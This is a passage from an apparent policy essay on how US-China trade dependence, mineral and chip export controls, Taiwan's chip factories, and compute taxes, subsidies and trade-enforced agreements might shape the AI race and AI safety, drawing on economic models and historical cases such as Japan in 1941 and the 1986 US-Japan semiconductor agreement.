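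It is also hard to separate trade's effect on conflict from conflict's effect on trade, because companies trade less with a country that their own may soon fight. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated both effects at once and found that conflict reduces trade but trade doesn't reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied that this result came from poor controls for countries' size and distance from each other, and that with better controls trade does promote peace.

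*Make Trade Not War?*, by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008), offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. In their data for 1950–2000, two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely to if they traded a lot with other countries. A country with many other partners can more easily do without one.

Trade probably makes war somewhat less likely, at least between countries that would struggle to replace each other as trading partners. But these studies measure fighting, not investment in technology, and two countries could go decades without a militarised dispute while each built AI as fast as it could.

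The usual measures of trade also miss the kind of dependence that matters most for AI. Trade in goods between the United States and China was worth about $582 billion in 2024, or 2% of American GDP. The US Geological Survey estimates that American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries were worth only about $170 million. Halting those imports entirely would hardly change the trade figures, but could stop car factories within weeks.

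### Expected trade and the fear of being cut off

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that leaders care less about how much they trade now than about how much they expect to trade in the future. He set out the theory in a 1996 article and a 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*. Dependence gives a country a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but a reason to fight while it still can if it expects its partner to cut it off.

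A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that continued trade is worth B to a country, that losing it would cost C, and that the country thinks trade will continue with probability p. Relying on trade is then worth

pB − (1 − p)C.

The table compares a heavily dependent country (B = 10, C = 30) with a lightly dependent one (B = 2, C = 6):

| Chance that trade continues | Value of relying on trade, heavy dependence | Value of relying on trade, light dependence |
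|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 70% | −2 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −10 | −2 |

If going to war to seize the supply is worth −5, the heavily dependent country prefers war once the chance that trade continues falls below 62.5%, while the lightly dependent country prefers war only once that chance falls below 12.5%.

Copeland's theory is about war and peace, but a country that fears being cut off can often build its own supply instead of going to war. If building costs 2, the heavily dependent country will start once the chance of continued trade falls below 70%, well before war looks attractive. Once it has built enough, it has little reason to fight over the supply. We should therefore expect worsening trade relations to lead first to a burst of domestic investment, and to war mainly where a country can't make what it needs.

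In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how one country can cut another off from global networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each business wants to use the bank, supplier or cable that everyone else uses. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, European and American pressure led the payment-messaging network SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to get paid for its oil.

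Dependence of this kind gives power to whichever side controls the hub, and it restrains both when each controls a hub that the other needs. The United States can block sales of the best AI chips, and China can block sales of refined minerals. Both governments also learn a lot from issuing licences. A company that applies to China for rare earths has to say who will use them and for what, much as an exporter of American chips has to identify its customers.

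### Europe in 1914 and Japan in 1941

The First World War is the standard objection to the theory that trade brings peace. Germany fought Britain and Russia even though Britain was its largest export market, Russia got nearly half its imports from Germany, and Lloyd's of London insured much of the German merchant fleet.

But as Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012) point out in *Trading on Preconceptions*, the crisis of 1914 began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, not between the countries that traded most, and then spread through alliances. The more closely connected western powers had settled several earlier crises, including two over Morocco, without war. This is a fair defence, though it means accepting that trade couldn't hold back the western powers once their allies were fighting.

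Austria-Hungary had itself weakened its trade with Serbia. In 1906 it closed its border to Serbian livestock, in what people called the Pig War, to punish Serbia for seeking closer ties with Bulgaria and buying arms elsewhere. Serbia, which had been selling most of its exports to Austria-Hungary, found other buyers, raised money in France, and came out of the dispute less dependent and more hostile.

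Copeland thinks German leaders feared losing access to markets and raw materials as rival empires closed their borders. Historians more often stress German fears that Russia's army would soon be too strong to beat. Both fears gave Germany a reason to fight in 1914 rather than later, so the case fits Copeland's theory but doesn't clearly support it over a purely military explanation.

Britain also tried to use its hubs. It dominated shipping, insurance and international finance, and on its first full day at war it cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. According to the historian Nicholas Lambert, the navy had planned to bring down the German economy quickly by denying it all these services. The government retreated from the plan within weeks because it was hurting British businesses and neutral countries, above all the United States. Other historians doubt that the plan was so ambitious.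 But governments that control a hub often face the same difficulty, because many of its customers are in friendly countries.

Japan in 1941 fits Copeland's theory much better. It imported nearly all its oil, about four-fifths of it from the United States. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and America had already restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Some historians think he meant to let a limited amount of oil through, but officials never released the money to pay for it. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, which cut off oil from the Dutch East Indies.

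Japan had enough oil in storage to last about two years in peacetime, and less in war. In October the navy's chief of staff told his colleagues that the fleet was burning 400 tons an hour. Each month of negotiation therefore made Japan weaker. The government could withdraw from China, as the Americans demanded, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. It chose to seize the oil, and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December to keep the American fleet from interfering.

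Japan's ambitions predated the embargo. Its officers had wanted an empire with its own raw materials since seeing Germany blockaded in the First World War, and America acted because Japan was already expanding. But the embargo made the war come sooner, because it limited the time Japan had to become self-sufficient. Japan had also tried to reduce its dependence on imports by making synthetic fuel, but the large programme it began in 1937 fell far short of its production targets.

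An embargo on AI chips puts much less time pressure on its target than the 1941 oil embargo put on Japan. Chips keep working for years after the last delivery, whereas oil is used up, so a country cut off from new chips falls behind gradually. China can also make its own chips, even if they are worse, while Japan had very little oil of its own. The pressure would be more like that of 1941 if Chinese leaders came to believe that America was a year or two from a decisive AI system, because even falling behind gradually would then look irreversible.

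### Minerals for chips

China began to use its minerals against American chip controls before Trump returned to office. In December 2024, the day after the Biden administration widened the controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36% of the world's antimony.

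Rare earths proved a stronger weapon. They are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, hard drives, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

The two governments then started to trade minerals for technology. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in early July under a deal in which China would approve more mineral exports. When the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the agreement on magnets.

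A second round began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded on 9 October with much wider rare-earth controls, which covered foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). These closely resembled American controls on foreign goods made with American technology. China's Commerce Ministry also said it would judge applications case by case if the material was for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

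Neither side carried out its largest threat. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. According to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025), the White House said China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years. The United States would drop the threatened 100% tariff, roll back its rule on subsidiaries and halve its 20% fentanyl tariff.

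The leaders extended the truce during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, and China formally announced its part on 9 November, the day before the truce was due to expire. The extension lasts only until 10 January 2027. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that China also kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended but left a 10% tariff in place.

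Both governments were dissatisfied by then. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets weren't arriving in the expected quantities. A former Chinese official quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) said that Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step. Doing so leaves China something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher, but it also makes the Americans doubt that China will ever deliver.

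NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes an unspoken bargain behind the truce, in which America held off on new technology restrictions as long as Chinese minerals kept flowing. The most revealing test began on 16 November, when the United States announced its rule against Chinese companies renting chips abroad. China said the rule broke the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. It could easily retaliate by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire as scheduled on 27 November, which would bring the ban back.

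Instead, on 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals by two months. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences and can't sell these minerals to the American military. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks that China needs to stop export controls from escalating and that renewed curbs on rare earths would destroy the truce.

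China's restraint is good evidence that dependence can prevent a sudden break, though Beijing may also have expected weak enforcement of the chip rule or wanted to save its strongest response. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* calls the Match Act, the American bill to restrict chipmaking tools, a "pretty big red line for China". The same episode shows that China's minerals did little to deter Washington, which went ahead with the chip rule three days before the leaders met.

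Relations were getting worse again by early December. The United States had proposed a new tariff of 20% on Chinese goods, which could rise to 40%, according to Times Leader's *China and other US trading partners hit back* (2026). China had announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots, after the United States restricted foreign robots in July. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

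### What each side held back

The truce covered tariffs, minerals and some export restrictions. It left AI development alone, as the position in early December 2026 shows:

| Measure | Treatment under the truce |
|---|---|
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
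| China's April 2025 controls on seven rare earths | Eased on paper, but shipments remain far below earlier levels |
| American restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Suspended for a year in November 2025 |
| American ban on selling Blackwell chips to China | Kept throughout |
| American limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tightened in November 2026 |
| Each country's investment in AI and chips | Not included |

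CNA also cites American media reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen. He told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." So the American side did hold back a restriction on China's AI industry. To the extent that the truce prevented such restrictions, it allowed China to develop AI faster.

The truce therefore restrained the rivalry by making competition less hostile, but it may have slightly sped up AI development. It did nothing directly for safety, though it may have helped indirectly by keeping the two governments talking, since they used the same meetings to discuss AI.

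A stronger form of dependence might slow AI. If China stopped all exports of rare earths and gallium for a year or more, shortages could eventually delay chipmaking machines, hard drives and cooling equipment. But weapons and car factories would suffer too, probably sooner, so the American government would treat the ban as an attack on the whole economy. Threatening such a ban is useful for preventing an equally large threat, but it is a poor way to persuade a laboratory to spend six more months testing a model.

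### Taiwan

Both countries also depend on Taiwan's chip factories. People call this dependence the "silicon shield", because an invasion would hurt the attacker too. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. They rely on constant contact with suppliers of chemicals, parts and software in Europe, Japan and America. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output.

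In 1941, Japan could hope to capture the oil wells of the Dutch East Indies and pump the oil itself, but China couldn't expect to capture TSMC in working order. Chips therefore give China almost no reason to invade Taiwan.

But China could gain from the factories' destruction if it expected to lose the AI race. American controls have cut Chinese designers of AI chips off from TSMC's best production, which removes part of China's stake in keeping the factories safe. Nvidia still relies on that production, so an interruption would hurt American AI development more than Chinese. Werner and the Cairo Review both worry that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought America was about to win. This is speculation about the plans of a secretive government, and China's wider economy would still suffer enormously.

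The United States has responded to the same danger by bringing production home. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that America make half the chips it needs at home and buy the other half from Taiwan. Taiwan's government refused to negotiate on those terms, and it tries to keep TSMC's newest manufacturing processes on the island. Many Taiwanese fear that America would have less reason to defend them if it no longer needed their factories. The United States was arming Taiwan decades before anyone made advanced chips there, so its support doesn't depend on chips alone. But that support might weaken under a president who judged alliances mainly by their economic benefit to America.

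A factory in Arizona gives AI companies some protection if a war cuts off chips from Taiwan, and it also adds to the world's supply. The fear of losing Taiwan's chips therefore makes Washington cautious about a war, but it is also a reason to make more of the chips the AI race depends on.

### How dependence feeds investment

Governments that have suffered one cut-off usually start preparing for the next. In 2010, Japan accused China of halting rare-earth shipments during a dispute over a fishing boat. Economists still argue about how far shipments fell, but Japan treated the threat as real. It financed the Australian mining company Lynas, built up stocks and paid its manufacturers to use less. Its reliance on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

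The United States did something similar in 2025, when the Defense Department invested in a Californian mine and the government made mineral agreements with other countries. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that in November 2026 Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier". He also said America would have everything it needed within ten months. Japan's experience makes this hard to believe, because Japan was still buying more than half its supply from China ten years later.

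China is just as eager to stop depending on America. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, quoted by NDTV Profit, says China's priority is to wean itself off the United States within two to three years. Investors seemed to expect the November chip rule to help it do so. The day after Washington announced the rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, while those of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%.

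Each government also tries to keep the other dependent on it. The United States restricts exports of chipmaking tools so that China can't easily replace Nvidia. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports an American warning that new Chinese rules create risks for companies that diversify their suppliers, and could expose them to confiscation if they obey American export controls. China replied that the rules target no particular country. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) that China is systematically placing controls on technologies in which its companies play a key role. These controls give China new sources of leverage as the old ones lose their value.

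A government that controls a hub has to decide whether to use its leverage now or save it. Each use gives customers a reason to look elsewhere, as Serbia did after the Pig War, but the leverage also weakens if customers are already leaving. If Beijing believed that the United States would soon replace Chinese minerals, it would have a reason to use its leverage while it still had it. A boast that the United States needs only ten months to replace them may therefore make the truce less stable, even if it is untrue.

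Ending mutual dependence would probably speed up Chinese AI development more than American, which is the opposite of what Washington wants from its chip controls. When China builds chip factories to replace American suppliers, it directly increases the computing power available to its laboratories. American mines and refineries mostly protect supplies the country already has, so they do little to speed up its AI.

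For the next few years, neither country can cut off the other without serious harm to itself. The danger will grow if one becomes self-sufficient well before the other, because breaking the truce would then do it little harm but would still badly hurt its rival.

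## Using compute prices, subsidies and taxes to favour safety

A government can try to influence AI by changing the price of computing power, without banning any sales. Developers buy or rent most of their compute, so its price can affect how much they use and perhaps what they use it for. A tax would make compute more expensive for everyone, and a subsidy could help whichever developer takes more care. Neither requires inspecting laboratories, which is much of their appeal. But developers use the same chips for capability research and safety research, so a higher price may lead them to cut back on either.

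### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this decision. Each player, which could be a company or a state, buys compute and divides it between performance work (Xp) and safety work (Xs). Its performance is

p = B·Xp^β

and its safety is

s = A·Xs^α·p^−θ.

A and B measure how productive the player is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more compute. With an exponent of 0.5, a player needs four times the compute to double the result. The parameter θ measures the strength of the trade-off between safety and performance. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. When it is negative, capability helps safety, as it might for driverless cars, since few people would buy one that crashed.

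Safety, s, is the odds that a player avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. A player's chance of winning is its share of all players' total performance, so a player that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two-thirds of the time. Winning is worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every player loses a fixed amount if there is one. In the main version of the model, both winners and losers can cause a disaster.

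If the players are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. To see why, multiply all of a player's compute by c. Its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ is above α/β. With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1, and doubling everyone's compute has these effects:

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
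| Change in s | Multiplied by 1.19 | Multiplied by 0.84 |
| One player's chance of avoiding a disaster, if it was 80% | 83% | 77% |
| Chance that neither of two such players causes one, if it was 64% | 68% | 59% |

These figures assume that players keep splitting their compute in the same proportions. In the full model, players choose the split again after a price change, but the dividing line stays the same. When θ is 1.5, a player that doubles its performance compute needs 2.8 times as much safety compute to stay as safe as before.

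Suppose the United States and China both subsidise compute until their developers can afford twice as much, so that neither gains an advantage over the other. If θ is 1.5, the subsidies make a disaster more likely, and a tax in both countries would make one less likely. If θ is 0.5, these effects are reversed. Subsidies would also bring powerful AI sooner and give everyone less time to prepare, which the model leaves out because it does not include time.

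Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and others at Anthropic, which found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew. That suggests a low θ, but only for small models and everyday harms such as rude or dangerous answers. The break-ins of 2026 suggest a higher one, because weaker models couldn't have carried them out. θ may also vary by type of harm, and could be low for faults that customers notice and high for rare catastrophes. Cheaper compute would then give us better products and a greater chance of disaster.

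### Helping one side

A government might instead give cheap compute to one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely unless θ is fairly low, but a large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely.

A small subsidy does harm for the same reason as a general price cut, because the favoured player adds performance faster than it adds safety. A very large one puts that player so far ahead that extra performance adds little to its chance of winning, so it may as well spend its cheap compute on safety. When two players are level, one that improves its performance by 10% raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. When one is already nine times as capable as its rival, the same improvement raises its chance only from 90% to 90.8%.

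But with β at 0.5, being nine times as capable takes 81 times as much performance compute, and America has only about five times China's computing capacity. If both countries spent the same share of their capacity on performance, America would win 69% of the time, and a 10% improvement would raise that to 71%. The temptation to work on performance would be almost as strong as in an even race. No plausible subsidy would put one superpower far enough ahead to relax, and one company could get that far ahead only if its government more or less gave up on the other companies.

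The result also depends on the prize being fixed. If a better system is worth more in itself, a developer without serious rivals still has a reason to keep improving its system.

When one player is better at turning compute into performance, which player to help depends on θ. When θ is low, helping the weaker player is safer, at least if losers can cause disasters, because both players are willing to work on safety and a bigger gap would push the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, helping the stronger player is better, because closing the gap would intensify the race. In Jensen and colleagues' example, where a subsidy halves the price for one player, subsidising nobody is safest at the highest values of θ.

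Government subsidies for the more careful developer don't always improve safety. Jensen and colleagues model players who disagree about how hard safety is. If one player thinks it trivially easy, subsidising the other is safer. But if the disagreement is small, subsidising the more careful player can make things worse, and the same is often true when players differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. The careless player responds to its rival's subsidy by cutting corners, and the careful one may not be able to make up for it. Subsidising the careless player takes some pressure off it, and the careful player doesn't cut its own safety work by as much to compete.

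The finding that a much more careful player deserves support holds only if nobody but the winner can cause a disaster, which is a poor description of AI. Real companies may also differ too little in how careful they are to justify this support. Anthropic scored only a little higher than OpenAI in the latest AI Safety Index, and a government that gave Anthropic cheap chips on that basis could make OpenAI less careful without making Anthropic much safer.

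Jensen and colleagues can't prove these results mathematically. They use a program that starts with a guess, lets each player choose the best response to the others' last choices, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They then check each claim at a limited number of settings. In their model, nobody can enter or leave the race, although a high price might drive out small developers and a subsidy might attract new ones. The model also treats compute as the only input, leaving out data and talented researchers.

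The most serious limit for our purposes is the assumption that one authority sets every player's price and knows how the players differ. A national government comes close to this with its own companies, but no such authority exists above the United States and China. Washington can use export controls to raise the price China pays for compute and subsidies to lower the price its own companies pay, but it does so as a competitor in the race.

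### Penalties and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers respond to each other's behaviour rather than to a price. In each round, a developer either works safely, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or works unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings. Over time, developers copy those who do well.

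A safe developer can penalise an unsafe one by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also reward a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either costs the developer some of its own speed. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the effects are roughly these:

| Chance that unsafe work ends in a setback | Better for developers as a group | Their choice without incentives | Effect of penalties | Effect of rewards |
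|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Can suppress useful work | Harmless |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe | Usually the larger improvement | Help if they are cheap for their effect |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None needed | None needed |

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that penalties are stronger when the risk is clearly high. But in their model a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, so unsafe work can look best for the group even with a 30% chance of failure. If a failure could kill bystanders, the range in which penalties do harm would shrink to almost nothing, and uncertainty about the risk would become a reason to use penalties.

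In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers impose these incentives on each other, although the paper describes them as government taxes and subsidies. This makes the model more useful for thinking about states, which also have no government above them. Two of its results apply to states. Strong penalties can work even if they slow the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards help safe behaviour spread while they last, but they tend to die out because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards than by giving them.

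An experiment casts some doubt on penalties. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

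Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development, and neither did people's general appetite for risk. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind seemed to have a similar effect. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The 338 people in the analysis were also not making decisions for companies or countries. Still, the result suggests that a government that already punishes recklessness heavily may gain little by doubling the fine if a rival is visibly acting recklessly without being punished.

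The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises models of AI regulation more broadly. Most assume that the winner takes everything and leave out the users and institutions around the developers. None of these models includes the incentive a company has to be careful when its customers would leave after a scandal.

### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

Governments have deliberately raised the price of chips before, though not for safety. In the mid-1980s American companies accused Japanese ones of selling memory chips below cost. Prices had collapsed during a slump in the computer market. The 256K DRAM, a common chip, fell from $31 to $3 between early 1984 and mid-1985, and all but two of the American companies that sold such chips to others stopped making them.

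In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed the Semiconductor Trade Agreement. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, and Japan's trade ministry promised to monitor prices in other countries too. According to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), a secret letter also mentioned a 20% share of Japan's market for foreign producers.

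Officials had based the first minimum prices on old production data, and the American price of a 256K chip rose at once. By late September it had almost doubled, as Irwin reports in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. It came down again the next quarter because officials had better data.

Evasion followed almost as quickly, as traders bought chips cheaply in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. Irwin notes that a car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a difference of $2 a chip made one trip worth more than $40,000. The Japanese ministry had no legal power to make companies cut production, so it advised them to do so and slowed the paperwork of those that ignored the advice. The companies complied properly only after President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods in April 1987.

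By early 1988 there was a severe shortage of memory chips. Flamm (1993) reports in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* that US prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled within months. It is unclear how much the agreement contributed to this. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to surging demand for computers, and says the production cuts made it worse. A former Commerce Department official told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that it was "really not true" that the accord had greatly disrupted supplies. Either way, expensive memory didn't stop the computer boom, which suggests that a moderate compute tax might not cool the AI boom.

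Most of the benefits went to people the American government hadn't meant to help. Japanese producers made about $1.2 billion in 1988 on one type of memory chip alone, which they could spend on research. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) reports that the minimum price didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their foreign competitors. The discussion paper *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* argues that the price floor turned a competitive market into a cartel. Flamm finds signs that Japanese producers kept cooperating after their government stopped telling them to.

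High prices also sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, three South Korean companies that the agreement didn't cover. No American company returned to the market. In 1992 the American producer Micron filed a dumping complaint against the Korean companies too. Samsung and SK Hynix, which grew out of Hyundai's chip business, now make most of the fast memory that AI processors need.

The American computer makers IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group in 1989 and got the minimum prices dropped from the 1991 version of the agreement.

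One advantage of a compute tax is that governments would collect the extra money instead of chipmakers, but the other problems would remain. If Washington and Beijing agreed to tax advanced chips, companies would have a reason to build data centres in countries that hadn't joined. If the tax covered Nvidia's chips but not Huawei's, Huawei would be in the position Samsung was in. New producers would probably take longer to appear than in the 1980s, since only ASML makes the machines needed for the best AI chips. But the users opposing the tax would be some of the richest companies in the world.

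### Conditions on public support

Governments often attach conditions to chip industry subsidies. Companies that take CHIPS Act grants cannot expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and those seeking the largest grants had to plan childcare for their workers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. These conditions concern jobs and national self-sufficiency rather than the safety of AI models.

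One American policy came closer. Days before leaving office in January 2025, Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have to provide clean power, follow security standards and evaluate the national-security risks of models they developed there. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before anyone could tell whether the conditions worked. As with Biden's other AI order, the change of party explains the revocation at least as well as competition with China does.

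Cash gives Washington little influence over companies with such large budgets of their own. Land, permits and power connections give it more, because money can't always buy them quickly. A company facing a wait of several years for electricity might well accept an outside safety audit to get it sooner. The deal as a whole would make development safer and still speed up the state's own companies, so the state could keep the audit condition even if its rival had none.

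Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. The government would need a way to check that the developer keeps this commitment. Otherwise the developer could do its existing safety work on the subsidised chips and move its own chips to capability research.

Giving public compute to outside researchers avoids this problem, because the government decides which projects get it. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power, and its first priorities included work on safe and trustworthy AI.

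### Public money for safety research

Safety research is the easiest thing for a state to support on its own, because it is cheap and doesn't slow the country's companies. The state also benefits if the findings reach a rival, because a disaster in the rival's laboratory could hurt everyone.

Subsidies for safety research are tiny compared with the industry's capital spending. Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and its partners, to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. In 2026, the four big American companies' capital spending equals that amount about every 15 minutes.

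The effect of such funding is uncertain. In Jensen and colleagues' model, better safety methods raise A, so the same compute makes a system safer. A developer might respond by moving some compute from safety to performance, which would cancel part of the gain. Some safety research also makes AI more useful. Researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions helped develop training from human feedback, which later helped make chatbots a commercial success. A government that wanted to avoid speeding up the race would do better to fund work with less commercial value, such as tests for whether a model is hiding what it can do.

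### What governments buy

A government can also refuse to buy AI that doesn't meet a safety standard. A similar policy worked for energy efficiency. In 1993 President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers that met the new Energy Star standard. The government was such a large customer that many manufacturers adopted the standard for their ordinary products too.

The American government is a small customer for AI companies. Its AI contracts over the decade to 2023 came to less than the industry now spends in a week. Its purchasing standards also reflect its own priorities. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, requirements that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

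A state would probably keep a safety standard for civilian offices whatever its rival did, because an unreliable system harms the agency that buys it. An army that feared falling behind would be more tempted to make exceptions. Purchasing rules also cover only the products a company sells, so they would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing.

### Taxing chips or taxing the prize

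A chip tariff could work as a compute tax, but governments have avoided using one this way. When Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026, he exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff spared the companies that a compute tax would be meant to slow.

Even a tax without exemptions might not slow developers for long. If they stick to their spending plans and, as Gan assumes, their compute doubles every six months, a tax that doubled the price of compute would set them back six months, and a 25% tax about two. After that, their compute would grow as fast as before unless the tax kept rising.

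A state is unlikely to keep such a tax if its rival has none, because the tax would slow only its own developers, who could avoid it by renting compute abroad. If the state was ahead, the tax would also narrow its lead, which makes the race more dangerous when θ is high.

Taxing the rival is much easier. Trump's 15% and 25% shares of the revenue from chip sales to China raise costs only for Chinese buyers, or for Nvidia if it absorbs them. Washington could keep taking these shares without Chinese agreement, but only as long as China wanted the chips, and none of the approved H200s had shipped by May 2026. If all 880,000 approved chips had sold for $25,000 each, a 25% share would have brought in $5.5 billion, about 275 times the budget of Britain's Alignment Project, but Washington didn't reserve any of the revenue for safety.

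A government could tax the winner's profits instead of its compute. This is close to the windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues study. They find that if companies sign before anyone knows who is ahead, a well-designed pledge can in theory make full safety worthwhile for all of them and leave each better off. Companies also gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. To stop anyone from holding back while others commit, the pledge could take effect only once every competitor has signed.

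A national tax could have the same effect without relying on the winner's promise, as long as the winner didn't become too powerful to tax. It wouldn't raise the cost of research, so a state could keep it more easily than a compute tax if its rival had neither. The main danger is that investors and founders would prefer a country that let them keep all their winnings. The tax would ease competition between companies in the same country, but not between the two governments, because neither can tax the other's winnings.

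## Agreements that use trade to reward and enforce restraint

Neither the United States nor China is likely to tax compute unilaterally, but they could agree to tax it together or to limit AI in some other way, and use trade to enforce the agreement. A country would get chips, market access or lower tariffs for keeping to the agreement, and lose them for breaking it. The agreement could slow development, for example by capping the size of training runs, or make it safer by requiring every frontier model to pass certain tests.

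### When losing trade is enough of a threat

Suppose that a country would gain G by secretly breaking the limit, that it would lose trade worth L if the others found out, and that their chance of finding out is q. If it keeps the gain either way, it does better to comply when

qL > G.

If a state would gain 4 from cheating and lose 10 in trade if caught, the others need a better than 40% chance of catching it to deter it. If it would gain 40, no inspection can deter it, because it would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. A leader who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" would sacrifice almost any amount of trade. Trade penalties are therefore much better suited to rules whose breach brings a modest advantage, such as skipping a safety test on a commercial model, than to a pause just short of superintelligence.

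The other members must be able to tell whether a country is keeping the limit, and soon enough to respond. If the reward is chips, they must also be able to track where the chips go, or outsiders will smuggle in what they can't buy. Each member also needs to see that its benefits depend only on keeping the limit. If Washington cut off chips over spying or Taiwan, China would learn that keeping the limit didn't protect its supply.

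Losing access to chips is also a slow penalty. If everyone else's compute doubled every six months and an expelled member got no new chips, its compute relative to theirs would fall to a quarter of its original level within a year. China, which makes its own chips, would fall behind more slowly.

### The ozone treaty

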